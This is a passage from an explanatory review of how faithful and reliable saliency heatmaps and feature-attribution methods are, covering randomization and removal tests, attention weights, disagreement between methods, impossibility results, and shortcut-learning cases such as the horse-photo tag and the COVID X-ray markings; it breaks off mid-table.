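These changes altered the ranking of ten methods. In Efficient MPRT, guided backpropagation moved above plain gradients and SmoothGrad. All ten methods' maps changed when the weights were randomized, so all ten passed if the test is treated as yes-or-no, but none came close to the score for a perfectly faithful map. In some settings, though, Efficient MPRT ranked purely random attributions above SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or a version of relevance propagation. Hedström and colleagues also rated the reliability of the tests themselves from 0 to 1. The original test scored 0.52 to 0.69, depending on the models and methods, and the efficient version scored 0.55 to 0.74.

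Results from 2026 still vary with the method and the number of layers randomised. *FedXCrop* (2026) ran the original test on a model that recognises crop diseases, using 40 pictures of apple leaves. When the final classifier was randomised, the rank correlation with the original map was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's correlation was still 0.81 when the last block of features was randomised as well, and fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when earlier blocks were randomised too. The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the test and that its apparent success at locating diseased spots should be interpreted with caution. Binder and colleagues' objection applies here, because the earlier layers were still intact when the similarity was high.

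The choice of similarity score can reverse the result. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. The maps (1.0, 1.1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.1, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although they rank the three features in opposite orders. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for a vision transformer that produces its own heatmap. The heatmaps before and after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but their top tenths of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), heatmaps from a variant of relevance propagation had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after VGG-16's last three fully connected layers were randomised, but SSIM fell to around 0.5.

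Randomising every layer removes the problem of leftover learning. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) did this for a new method whose maps resemble the output of an edge detector. Across 100 photographs, the regions selected before and after randomisation shared only 4% of their combined area, so the method's maps depended on the learned weights despite looking like edges. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) found a less reassuring result for relevance propagation. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, one version kept a rank correlation of 0.45 after every weight was randomised, the highest of all the methods tested. Yet the routes by which relevance travelled back through the network differed about as much as those of two unrelated random networks, so much of the change in the calculation was lost in the final map.

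### Removing the highlighted features

A removal test changes the input but not the model. Suppose a network gives a photograph a dog score of 0.9, of which the face contributes 0.5, the body 0.3, the grass 0.1 and the sky nothing. Map A ranks the regions in that order. Map B wrongly ranks the grass first. A deletion curve records the score as the regions are removed one by one, starting with the one the map ranks highest.

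| Regions deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A (face, body, grass, sky) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Map B (grass, face, body, sky) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.39 |

Map A has the smaller area, which is better. An insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred picture and adds the regions in the same order, so a larger area is better. That area is 0.66 for map A and 0.51 for map B.

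Tests of text models use the same idea. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted probability when the highest-scoring words are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain. If a model's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3 without those words and to 0.8 with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.1. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

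All these tests feed the model strange inputs. If a test covers a dog's face with a grey patch, the model's score may fall because it was trained only on ordinary photographs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ResNet-50 network classified 76.68% of normal test photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour. A new network trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed for the task, but the original network couldn't use it because the pictures were unlike those it was trained on.

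### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test picture and trains a new network from scratch. If accuracy falls, the pixels contained information that the new network couldn't get elsewhere.

They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, using a ranking that put those 4 last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as uninformative features were removed, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left to remove.

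They then tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three collections of photographs, training five networks on each modified dataset. For comparison, they deleted pixels at random and with an edge filter. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than random deletion on every dataset, and no better than the edge filter. Ordinary SmoothGrad also did worse than random deletion. Two related methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random deletion. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradient maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

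This result doesn't prove that gradients are worse than random at showing what the original network used. Suppose a network recognises dogs by the left eye, and a faithful heatmap marks that eye. If the left eye is deleted from the images, a new network trained on them can learn to use the right eye, and accuracy hardly changes. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model and that redundant features can hide an effect. They therefore measured accuracy at several levels of deletion, since it should eventually fall when the last redundant feature is removed.

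The shape of the deleted area also matters. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) deleted pixels from bird photographs in two ways that depended on neither the model nor the picture.

| Share deleted | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after deleting scattered pixels | 76% | 73% | 71% | 68% | 62% |
| Accuracy after deleting one rectangle | 66% | 44% | 28% | 17% | 5% |

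A network can fill in a scattered missing pixel from its neighbours, but removing a rectangle may remove a whole bird. The benchmark therefore gives a random rectangle an excellent score as an explanation. Song and colleagues also blurred real heatmaps. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet a Gaussian filter improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

This also casts doubt on some favourable results. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied the retraining test to small photographs. Deleting the pixels chosen by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation had no effect on accuracy until 70% were gone, whereas Grad-CAM was among the best methods. The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM benefited from its smoothness. When they smoothed their own method's maps, it caught up with Grad-CAM.

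A fixed replacement colour causes a separate problem. If software fills a bird's outline with grey, a retrained network may recognise the species from the silhouette. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) calls fixed replacement values a known pitfall and lists a successor, ROAD (remove and debias), designed to avoid it. But ROAD didn't solve the problem of blur. In Song and colleagues' tests, Gaussian blurring improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

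*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead places a requirement on the model's training. It calls an attribution faithful if the scores predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes the input, and if training prepared the model for that kind of change. A model trained on inputs with missing words can then be given a removal test without retraining. Most existing models haven't been trained this way, so their heatmaps can't meet this standard however good the scores are.

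### Tests with known answers

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by deciding in advance what a model has to use. Hooker and colleagues did this with their 16 features, and Yona and Greenfeld did it with their paired photographs. Larger benchmarks include CLEVR-XAI, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes in which the relevant objects are known, and FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds whose beaks, wings and other parts researchers can remove one at a time.

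How certain we can be about what the model used depends on the task design. If the label depends on the espresso, a network that is always right must use the espresso, but one that is right 77% of the time may have learned to use something else for part of the data. A method that finds one object among a few in a simple scene also may not work on a photograph in which fur, grass and lighting all contribute to the score.

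Researchers can also construct data that contains no real signal. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested language models on data where neither particular words nor their positions should have been linked to the labels. If a method still keeps favouring the first word, for example, there is a bias in the explanation, the model or both. According to the paper, comprehensiveness and sufficiency would probably be hard to interpret here, since there is no real signal to remove.

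Checking whether a heatmap falls on the labelled object in an ordinary photograph measures only plausibility, and can measure even that poorly. One common version, the pointing game, counts a hit if the highest-scoring pixel lies in the right region. If the region is a box that covers 60% of the photograph, a random pixel hits it 60% of the time. *Does Explainability Transfer?* found that methods based on class activation maps scored highest with boxes on most of its networks, but that exact object outlines showed this to be largely a ceiling effect, not accurate localisation.

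### The debate over attention weights

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued against heatmaps that colour each word by the weight an attention layer gives it. They studied recurrent networks, an older design that processes a text word by word, with an attention layer near the output. The weights usually agreed only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out one word at a time. For many texts, they also found a very different set of weights that gave almost the same prediction.

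For example, suppose three words have the values 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, and the layer passes on their weighted average. Weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 give 0.66. Weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 also give 0.66, but the heatmap then highlights the second word instead of the first.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text while keeping the rest of the network fixed, and that this doesn't show a trained model would ever produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention. They also transferred attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. It did better with the original weights than with equal weights or the alternative ones, so the original weights contained useful information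 about the words. But on some datasets the original network did about as well with equal weights, so attention could explain little there. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one wants from an explanation, and that attention weights may offer one plausible account even if others are possible.

The debate concerned networks with one attention layer, whereas a transformer has many, with other calculations in between. Recent tests favour methods that include those calculations. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) deleted the 196 patches of an image one by one, from the highest score down and then from the lowest score up, and subtracted the first area under the curve from the second. On the ImageNet photographs, attention rollout got 0.27, relevance propagation 0.34 and the paper's own method 0.38. In *HiLRP*, rollout also did worse than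 AttnLRP in the pointing game on two standard vision transformers (0.64 against 0.78, and 0.48 against 0.84). Rollout can't be used on many newer vision transformers, because they have no single grid of attention weights covering the whole image.

### Which methods pass now

*Playing the Network Backward* compared attribution methods on ViT-B/16 with 565 test photographs. Its measures included the area under the deletion curve for the first 20% of deletions and the share of the attribution inside the object's exact outline.

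| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Share inside the object (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 6.43 | 0.64 |
| SmoothGrad | 7.02 | 0.52 |
| The paper's new method | 7.48 | 0.71 |
| Kernel SHAP | 7.50 | 0.57 |
| Gradient | 8.08 | 0.41 |

The new method was best at keeping its highlights inside the object, but deleting what AttnLRP highlighted lowered the score more. The researchers had chosen each method's settings for localisation. When they chose them for the removal tests instead, the new method improved to 6.78, still worse than AttnLRP. They note that a sharper map can leave out evidence the network used from outside the object.

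For language models, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tested a way to include the influence of earlier answer tokens. The technique traces each part of the answer back through the earlier parts to the prompt. On Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 8 billion parameters, it improved all five attribution methods in all 40 removal tests on two sets of questions, by 11% on average. These gains are relative to the usual maps, and the tests still rely on deleting text.

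Taken together, the tests give most methods a mixed record.

| Method | Random weights | Removal without retraining | Removal with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Weak | Worse than random |
| Guided backpropagation | Barely changed in 2018; changed in some later tests | Better than gradients | Worse than random |
| Integrated gradients | Signs change, outlines remain | Weaker than guided backpropagation | Worse than random |
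| SmoothGrad | Mixed | Better than gradients | Worse than random, but the squared version does well |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | – | Good, perhaps because it is smooth |
| Relevance propagation, including AttnLRP | Some versions barely change | Among the best | – |
| Attention rollout | – | Weak | – |

A dash means that none of the experiments above gives a result. LIME and Kernel SHAP use only the model's outputs, so their scores will generally change if random weights change those outputs. But the outlines of their superpixels come from the photograph, so even a random network's heatmap can show the shape of a dog if the photograph contains one.

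A method that does well on one kind of network won't necessarily do well on another. *Does Explainability Transfer?* covered eight networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks didn't reliably hold for transformers. Some metrics can't rank the methods even on a single network. That benchmark and *HiLRP* both used faithfulness correlation, which checks whether the attributions of deleted features match the resulting changes in the model's score. It barely separated the methods on modern vision transformers, and *HiLRP* warns that comparisons based on it can't distinguish valid explanations from invalid ones.

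## Why can two heatmaps of the same prediction disagree?

For the function x₁ · x₂ at the input (2, 3), integrated gradients and Shapley values both give x₁ and x₂ attributions of 3 each with a baseline of (0, 0). With a baseline of (1, 1), both methods give 2 and 3. The function equals 1 at that baseline and 6 at the input, so the attributions sum to 5. For Shapley values, x₁ adds 1 if it changes before x₂ and 3 if it changes after, which averages 2. Similarly, x₂ adds 2 if it changes first and 4 if it changes second, which averages 3. Integrated gradients multiplies each input's average slope by the distance it moves from the baseline, which is 2 × 1 = 2 for x₁ and 1.5 × 2 = 3 for x₂.

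Other baselines give more extreme answers, and the two methods match for these as well.

| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 6 | 0 |

These rows differ because each one divides up the change in score from a different baseline, not because any of them contains an error. A feature that has the same value in the baseline and the input can't have contributed to that change, so integrated gradients gives every black pixel an attribution of zero when the baseline is black, and every white pixel zero when it is white.

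### The same data on a different scale

The baseline can also change unintentionally. Suppose the lender from the earlier example starts recording income as the amount above 10, so that an income of 4 becomes −6, and adds 20 to the formula so that every applicant keeps the same score. Gradient × input now gives this applicant's income an attribution of 2 × (−6) = −12 instead of 2 × 4 = +8, so the cell turns from blue to red. If the baseline is the average applicant, the attribution stays at +2, because the average income also falls by 10.

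*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) compared heatmaps from two networks that classified handwritten digits. One network received pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other received values from −1 to 0. The researchers adjusted the constants in the first layer so that both networks gave the same output for every digit. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation produced identical maps for the two networks. Gradient × input, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline produced different maps. Integrated gradients produced identical maps when the baseline was a black image, with every pixel set to the lowest value in that network's data. SmoothGrad produced identical maps only when the method it was applied to did.

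Kindermans and colleagues concluded that a reliable method should pass this test, which they call input invariance. Integrated gradients fails it because of the baseline again. Zero means black on the first scale and white on the second, so the method compared the digit with a different picture each time. Passing the test also proves little by itself, since guided backpropagation passes it and still barely distinguishes a cat from a dog.

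### How often methods disagree

Different methods can also disagree even when they use the same baseline. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who regularly used attribution methods. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought the sizes of scores from different methods weren't comparable. They instead compared the top-ranked features, their order and their signs.

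The researchers turned these answers into six measures. The example below applies them to two made-up explanations of one loan decision. The first four measures use the top three features.

| | Debt | Income | Years employed | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | −3 | +2 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Explanation B | −4 | −1 | +2 | +0.5 |

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both top threes | 1.00 |
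| Rank agreement | The same, if also in the same position | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | The same, if also with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | The same, if both position and sign match | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole order | 0.80 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 0.83 |

Two explanations can match perfectly on one measure and poorly on another, so a statement that methods "often disagree" means little unless we know which measure was used.

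Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. One of their datasets, COMPAS, describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for several defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but they calculated it for the top five of seven features, and two random rankings would share 71% of their top five on average.

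Gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. We would expect this from the formulas, since gradients and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity and the other two measure contributions.

Disagreement was worse for a model that sorted news articles by topic. Among the top 11 words, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This measure is strict, because one extra word at the top of a list moves every other word out of position, but LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was 0.4 to 0.6. For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same large regions, whereas the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, was 0.001. Much of the disagreement between pixel-level maps may disappear when the features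 are larger.

### How practitioners choose

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 academics and industry practitioners pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which one they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that included it, and gradient × input in 7.0%. Their most common reasons were that one method had a better theory or a more recent paper (33%), that its explanation fitted their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

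None of these reasons is evidence about the particular explanation, and choosing by intuition rewards plausibility, not faithfulness.

Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and two used a measure of faithfulness. The paper's often-repeated figure, that 86% of practitioners use arbitrary rules or don't know what to do, is therefore based on 12 of 14 people.

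*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. This would spare practitioners from choosing between methods, but agreement isn't evidence of faithfulness. For example, gradient × input and occlusion give the same attributions for x₁ · x₂, but both credit the full product to each input and so count it twice.

### Nearly identical inputs

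A single method with a fixed baseline can still give very different maps for two inputs that look the same. For example, the gradient of min(x₁, x₂) is (1, 0) at (1, 1.01), where x₁ is smaller, and (0, 1) at (1.01, 1), where x₂ is smaller. The score is 1 at both points, but changing each feature by 0.01 moves the whole attribution from x₁ to x₂. Integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 0) switches in the same way, but Shapley values don't.

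A deep network has very many such switching points. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly. They made every pixel slightly brighter or darker at random, too little for a person to notice, and the network's predictions stayed the same. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were still in the top 1,000 after the change, whether the scores came from gradients, DeepLIFT or integrated gradients.

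The difference would look smaller on a screen than it sounds. In a 224×224 image, two unrelated maps would share only about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels, and Ghorbani and colleagues note that the random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. A viewer might notice nothing, but someone who relied on the exact location of a few bright pixels, for instance to decide where to take a biopsy, could be misled.

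Each gradient map correctly shows the network's slopes at its own input, and the maps differ because those slopes change quickly from one input to the next. A smoother map would be more stable but would describe the network's behaviour at that exact input less precisely.

Stability can also conflict with usefulness. Fokkema et al. (2023) proved that no single attribution method can always show people how to change an input to get a better decision while also varying only gradually with the input. Suppose a model accepts any value of −1 or below and any value of 1 or above, and an applicant can change their value by at most 1. An applicant at −0.5 has to lower it, so the attribution should be negative, while an applicant at 0.5 has to raise it, so the attribution should be positive. If the attribution changes gradually, it has to pass through zero somewhere in between, and an applicant there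 gets no advice, although a change in at least one direction would work. One solution is to report several attributions instead of one.

People can also deliberately make explanations misleading, according to earlier work reviewed in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025).

### Correlated features

Researchers have long disagreed about how to calculate Shapley values when features are correlated. Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP using the conditional version, which fills in missing features based on the known ones. The marginal or interventional version, which Günther and colleagues describe as widely used, fills them in with values from the whole dataset, regardless of the known features.

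Suppose a lender's data has columns for this year's income and last year's income, and the two are always equal. The average income is 3, and one applicant has 4. Three models all give the average applicant 6 points and this applicant 8, but they use different columns. Each cell of the table lists this year's income first.

| Model | Marginal attributions | Conditional attributions |
|---|---|---|
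| 2 × this year | +2, 0 | +1, +1 |
| 2 × last year | 0, +2 | +1, +1 |
| This year + last year | +1, +1 | +1, +1 |

Supporters of the marginal version can argue that the model in the first row never reads last year's income, so an explanation of the model shouldn't give that feature any credit. This matters if the law forbids the lender to use the second column. Supporters of the conditional version can reply that the three models treat every real applicant identically. The marginal version can only tell them apart by running them on applicants with an income of 4 this year and 3 last year, who don't exist. A complex model's output for an impossible applicant may be arbitrary, since nothing in training constrained it.

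Günther and colleagues proved a version of this second point. When all the data lie on the line where two features are equal, someone can change a model's marginal SHAP values by altering the model only away from that line, which leaves every prediction on the line the same. In the setting they studied, the values therefore give no information about how the model treats real cases beyond the prediction itself.

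Which version to use depends on whether one wants to know about the formula or about the information in the data. But both can highlight a feature that has no connection with the outcome. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model subtracts the usual pressure for the patient's age. A patient with a pressure of 150 where 140 is usual scores 10, while an average patient with 135 where 130 is usual scores 5. The difference between the scores is divided into +15 for blood pressure and −10 for age.

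Statisticians call age a suppressor variable here because it improves the prediction only by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. The −10 is faithful, since the model did subtract it. But a doctor who knows that age has nothing to do with the disease might see the −10 and reject a good model. LIME's argument for trust rests on the assumption that an expert knows which features should matter, and Haufe and colleagues argue that suppressors undermine it.

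Correlation also makes heatmaps change when someone retrains a model. One training run may rely on this year's income and the next on last year's. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. If two equally good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, one fixed ranking must be wrong about one of the models, unless it leaves the features tied. Averaging over many trained models is one way to accept such ties, but the result no longer describes the one model that makes the decisions.

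In *Signal or noise?*, heatmaps of heart traces had an average correlation of only 0.52 between networks that differed just in the random numbers used to start training. The average was 0.57 even for recognising a normal heart rhythm, where few parts of the trace should matter. All the networks performed well, but equally accurate networks can compute different functions. Even if each map is faithful to its own network, the maps are a poor guide to which parts of a heartbeat matter medically.

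### The impossibility theorem

People often read a positive attribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that for an important group of methods this inference can be no better than guessing. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The method is complete, so its attributions add up to the difference between the score and the baseline score.
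- The method is linear, so if a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.
- The class of possible models is moderately rich, which is easily true of neural networks.

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. Four one-feature models, each with baseline 0 and input 1, illustrate the main idea of the proof.

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 1 | Attribution | Score at 1.1 |
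|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1.1 |
| min(3x, 2 − x) | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.9 |
| max(2 − 3x, x) | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1.1 |
| 2 − x | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.9 |

With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at the input minus the score at the baseline, regardless of how the score changes between those two points. The first two models have the same attribution, but a small increase in x raises the score of one and lowers the score of the other. The last two models differ in the same way, but their shared attribution is negative.

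Suppose someone sees an attribution of +1 and says "the score will rise" with probability p. They are right about the first model with probability p and about the second with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1 whatever p is, just as they would if the person guessed without seeing the attribution. The argument extends to many features if we add together functions of one feature each. By linearity, each feature keeps the attribution it had in its own function, so seeing the other features' attributions doesn't help the person guess.

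The theorem concerns the worst case. It doesn't show that attributions are useless for the networks people train, which may rarely bend as sharply between the baseline and the input as the second model does. It also doesn't apply if we know that the model is simple. In the linear loan formula, if a debt that is 1 above average contributes −3, we know that the slope is −3. We can also easily find out what happens at 1.1 by running the model there. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test once someone has decided what they want to know.

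The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients because they aren't complete, and they would predict every direction in the table correctly. But they describe the model's behaviour only extremely close to the input. Günther and colleagues examined whether they reveal anything about its behaviour farther away.

One test of an explanation starts with all the models that a user considers possible and that give the observed prediction. The explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that those models could otherwise produce. By this test, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, since such a function can have any slope at one point and still take any values at a finite set of other points. They become informative if the user knows limits on how steep the function is and how fast its slope can change. SHAP is uninformative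 for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for trees with a known maximum depth. Without such limits, collecting explanations for any finite number of cases doesn't make either method informative.

This standard is demanding because it counts only what a user can conclude with certainty. A user who judged some models more likely than others might learn more, but Günther and colleagues leave that question to future work. The standard is also lenient, because an explanation counts as informative even if it rules out only a single unlikely pattern. Their results cover tables, not images or text. They think explanations can still help a developer who is looking for bugs and will check each suspicion. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest giving users information about the model's complexity or stability along with the explanation.

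### Asking a more precise question

These results don't rule out a method that answers one precisely stated question. For example, once we choose a rule for dividing joint effects among the features, we can calculate how much each feature contributed to the difference between this applicant's score and the average applicant's. It is a mistake to use those contributions to predict what the score would be if the debt were 1 lower, which we can find without an attribution method.

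Haufe and colleagues argue that the field has mostly invented algorithms first and then treated their output as the definition of importance. They observe that Ribeiro and colleagues never defined which features LIME should highlight, so there was no standard for judging its output wrong. They want researchers to state the problem first and then test methods on data for which they know the answer.

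*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) is built to answer a specific question, which is why a model's output differs between two particular inputs, such as a rejected loan application and an altered version that the model would accept. Both inputs are part of the question, so nobody has to choose a separate baseline. The method still needs a rule for dividing joint effects like the lender's 4-point bonus. Its rule depends on how the output changes between the two inputs, so the split isn't always equal. A method that always split joint effects equally would produce a different heatmap for the same two applications.

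## Can heatmaps reveal that a model relies on the wrong features?

A heatmap can help a developer find faults in a model even if it doesn't fully explain how the model works. If the heatmap highlights something suspicious, the developer can test that suspicion by changing the input and running the model again. The best-known successes of heatmaps came from finding faults this way.

Ordinary testing often misses these faults, as with the patient ID numbers in the argument for LIME, because test data often share the training data's spurious correlations (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026). In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added coughs to all the happy speech in a set of recordings. The model's score for recognising happiness rose from 0.761 to 0.943 (0.5 is guessing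 and 1 is perfect), probably because it had learned to detect coughs.

Researchers call a model's reliance on the wrong features the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was reading the questioners' facial expressions and couldn't answer without seeing a face.

### The photographer's tag

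In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique based on statistics of local image patterns. Both recognised horses very accurately, but layer-wise relevance propagation gave very different heatmaps for some photographs. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the picture's source. Nobody had noticed these tags, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs.

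When the researchers then cut the tag out of the pictures, the Fisher-vector classifier's score for "horse" fell considerably, while the network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher-vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". These edits prove that the Fisher-vector classifier used the tag, but the researchers used the heatmap to decide what to edit.

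Examining heatmaps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It computes a heatmap for every image of a class and sorts similar maps into groups, so that a person only has to interpret the groups. For the Fisher-vector classifier's horses, it found four:

- maps that highlighted a horse and rider
- maps that highlighted a tag in an upright picture
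- maps that highlighted a tag in a wide picture
- maps that highlighted hurdles and other riding scenery

SpRAy also revealed a fault in the neural network. Software had padded the photographs to make them square, and the padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use these borders to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

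### Markings on chest X-rays

In 2020, several research groups reported models that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected a problem because the positive and negative training cases usually came from different sources, so a model could use any difference between the sources to classify the X-rays. They built similar models, using 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from an American hospital. The models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

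DeGrave and colleagues used heatmaps to look for the cause. They made the maps with expected gradients, a method that averages integrated gradients over many baselines, in this case X-rays without COVID-19. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, the edges of the image, the diaphragm, and arrows drawn on the X-rays.

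To test whether the letters affected the predictions, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative X-ray and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these raised the negative X-ray's odds more than the letters had, and none lowered the positive X-ray's odds as much. In another test, moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture raised the predicted odds, although a patient's position has nothing to do with the disease.

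The heatmaps explained a failure that the Spanish X-rays had already exposed. Heatmaps alone might not have exposed it. Janizek told the Allen School (2021) that a model may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that "problems only become clear once you look at many images".

### Doctors and nurses

Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, using photographs from an image search engine. It did well on validation images from the same source but poorly on a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each job. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hair, and the network labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. The researchers then checked the training data and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

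They added pictures of female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same. The retrained network did better on the test set, and its heatmaps highlighted more suitable regions. Other evidence again helped identify the fault. A face shows age and expression as well as gender, so the maps alone couldn't show which of these the network was using.

### Would the heatmap have looked the same anyway?

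These cases don't show how often a heatmap highlights a tag that the model has not learned to use as a shortcut. In *Feature salience* (2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They trained one group of networks on photographs with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so the watermark helped to tell them apart. A second group was trained with the watermark on half of each, which made it useless as a clue, and a third group was trained without it.

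The first group had learned the shortcut. On the same scale as before, they scored 0.92 when the watermark was a clue, but only 0.79 when it was equally common on cats and dogs. The researchers then made heatmaps with five methods, including the version of relevance propagation that had highlighted the horse tag.

| Watermark in training | Attribution per pixel in that area, watermark present | Same area, watermark absent |
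|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | About twice the image average | About average |
| Equally on cats and dogs | About twice the image average | About average |
| Never | About twice the image average, and the highest of the three | About average |

Across the first two groups, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 61% to 70% of the variation in its attribution, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a clue in training explained only 2% or 3%. Some of the methods mainly responded to bright pixels. The researchers tested networks with the number scale reversed, so that dark pixels had high values. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate, but two of the five methods gave the watermarked area less attribution than it got without a watermark.

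Clark and colleagues show that a bright tag on a heatmap is weak evidence that the model learned to use the tag as a clue. The horse finding still holds because it rests on the cutting and pasting as well as the heatmaps, which in that case did differ between the two classifiers. A highlight on an uninformative watermark can also be correct, since a watermark covers part of the picture and can affect a network that was never trained on one.

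### Faults planted on purpose

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted four kinds of fault in image classifiers and compared heatmaps from up to 15 methods.

| Fault | Result |
|---|---|
| Every bird in training had a sky background and every dog a bamboo forest | The maps highlighted the background |
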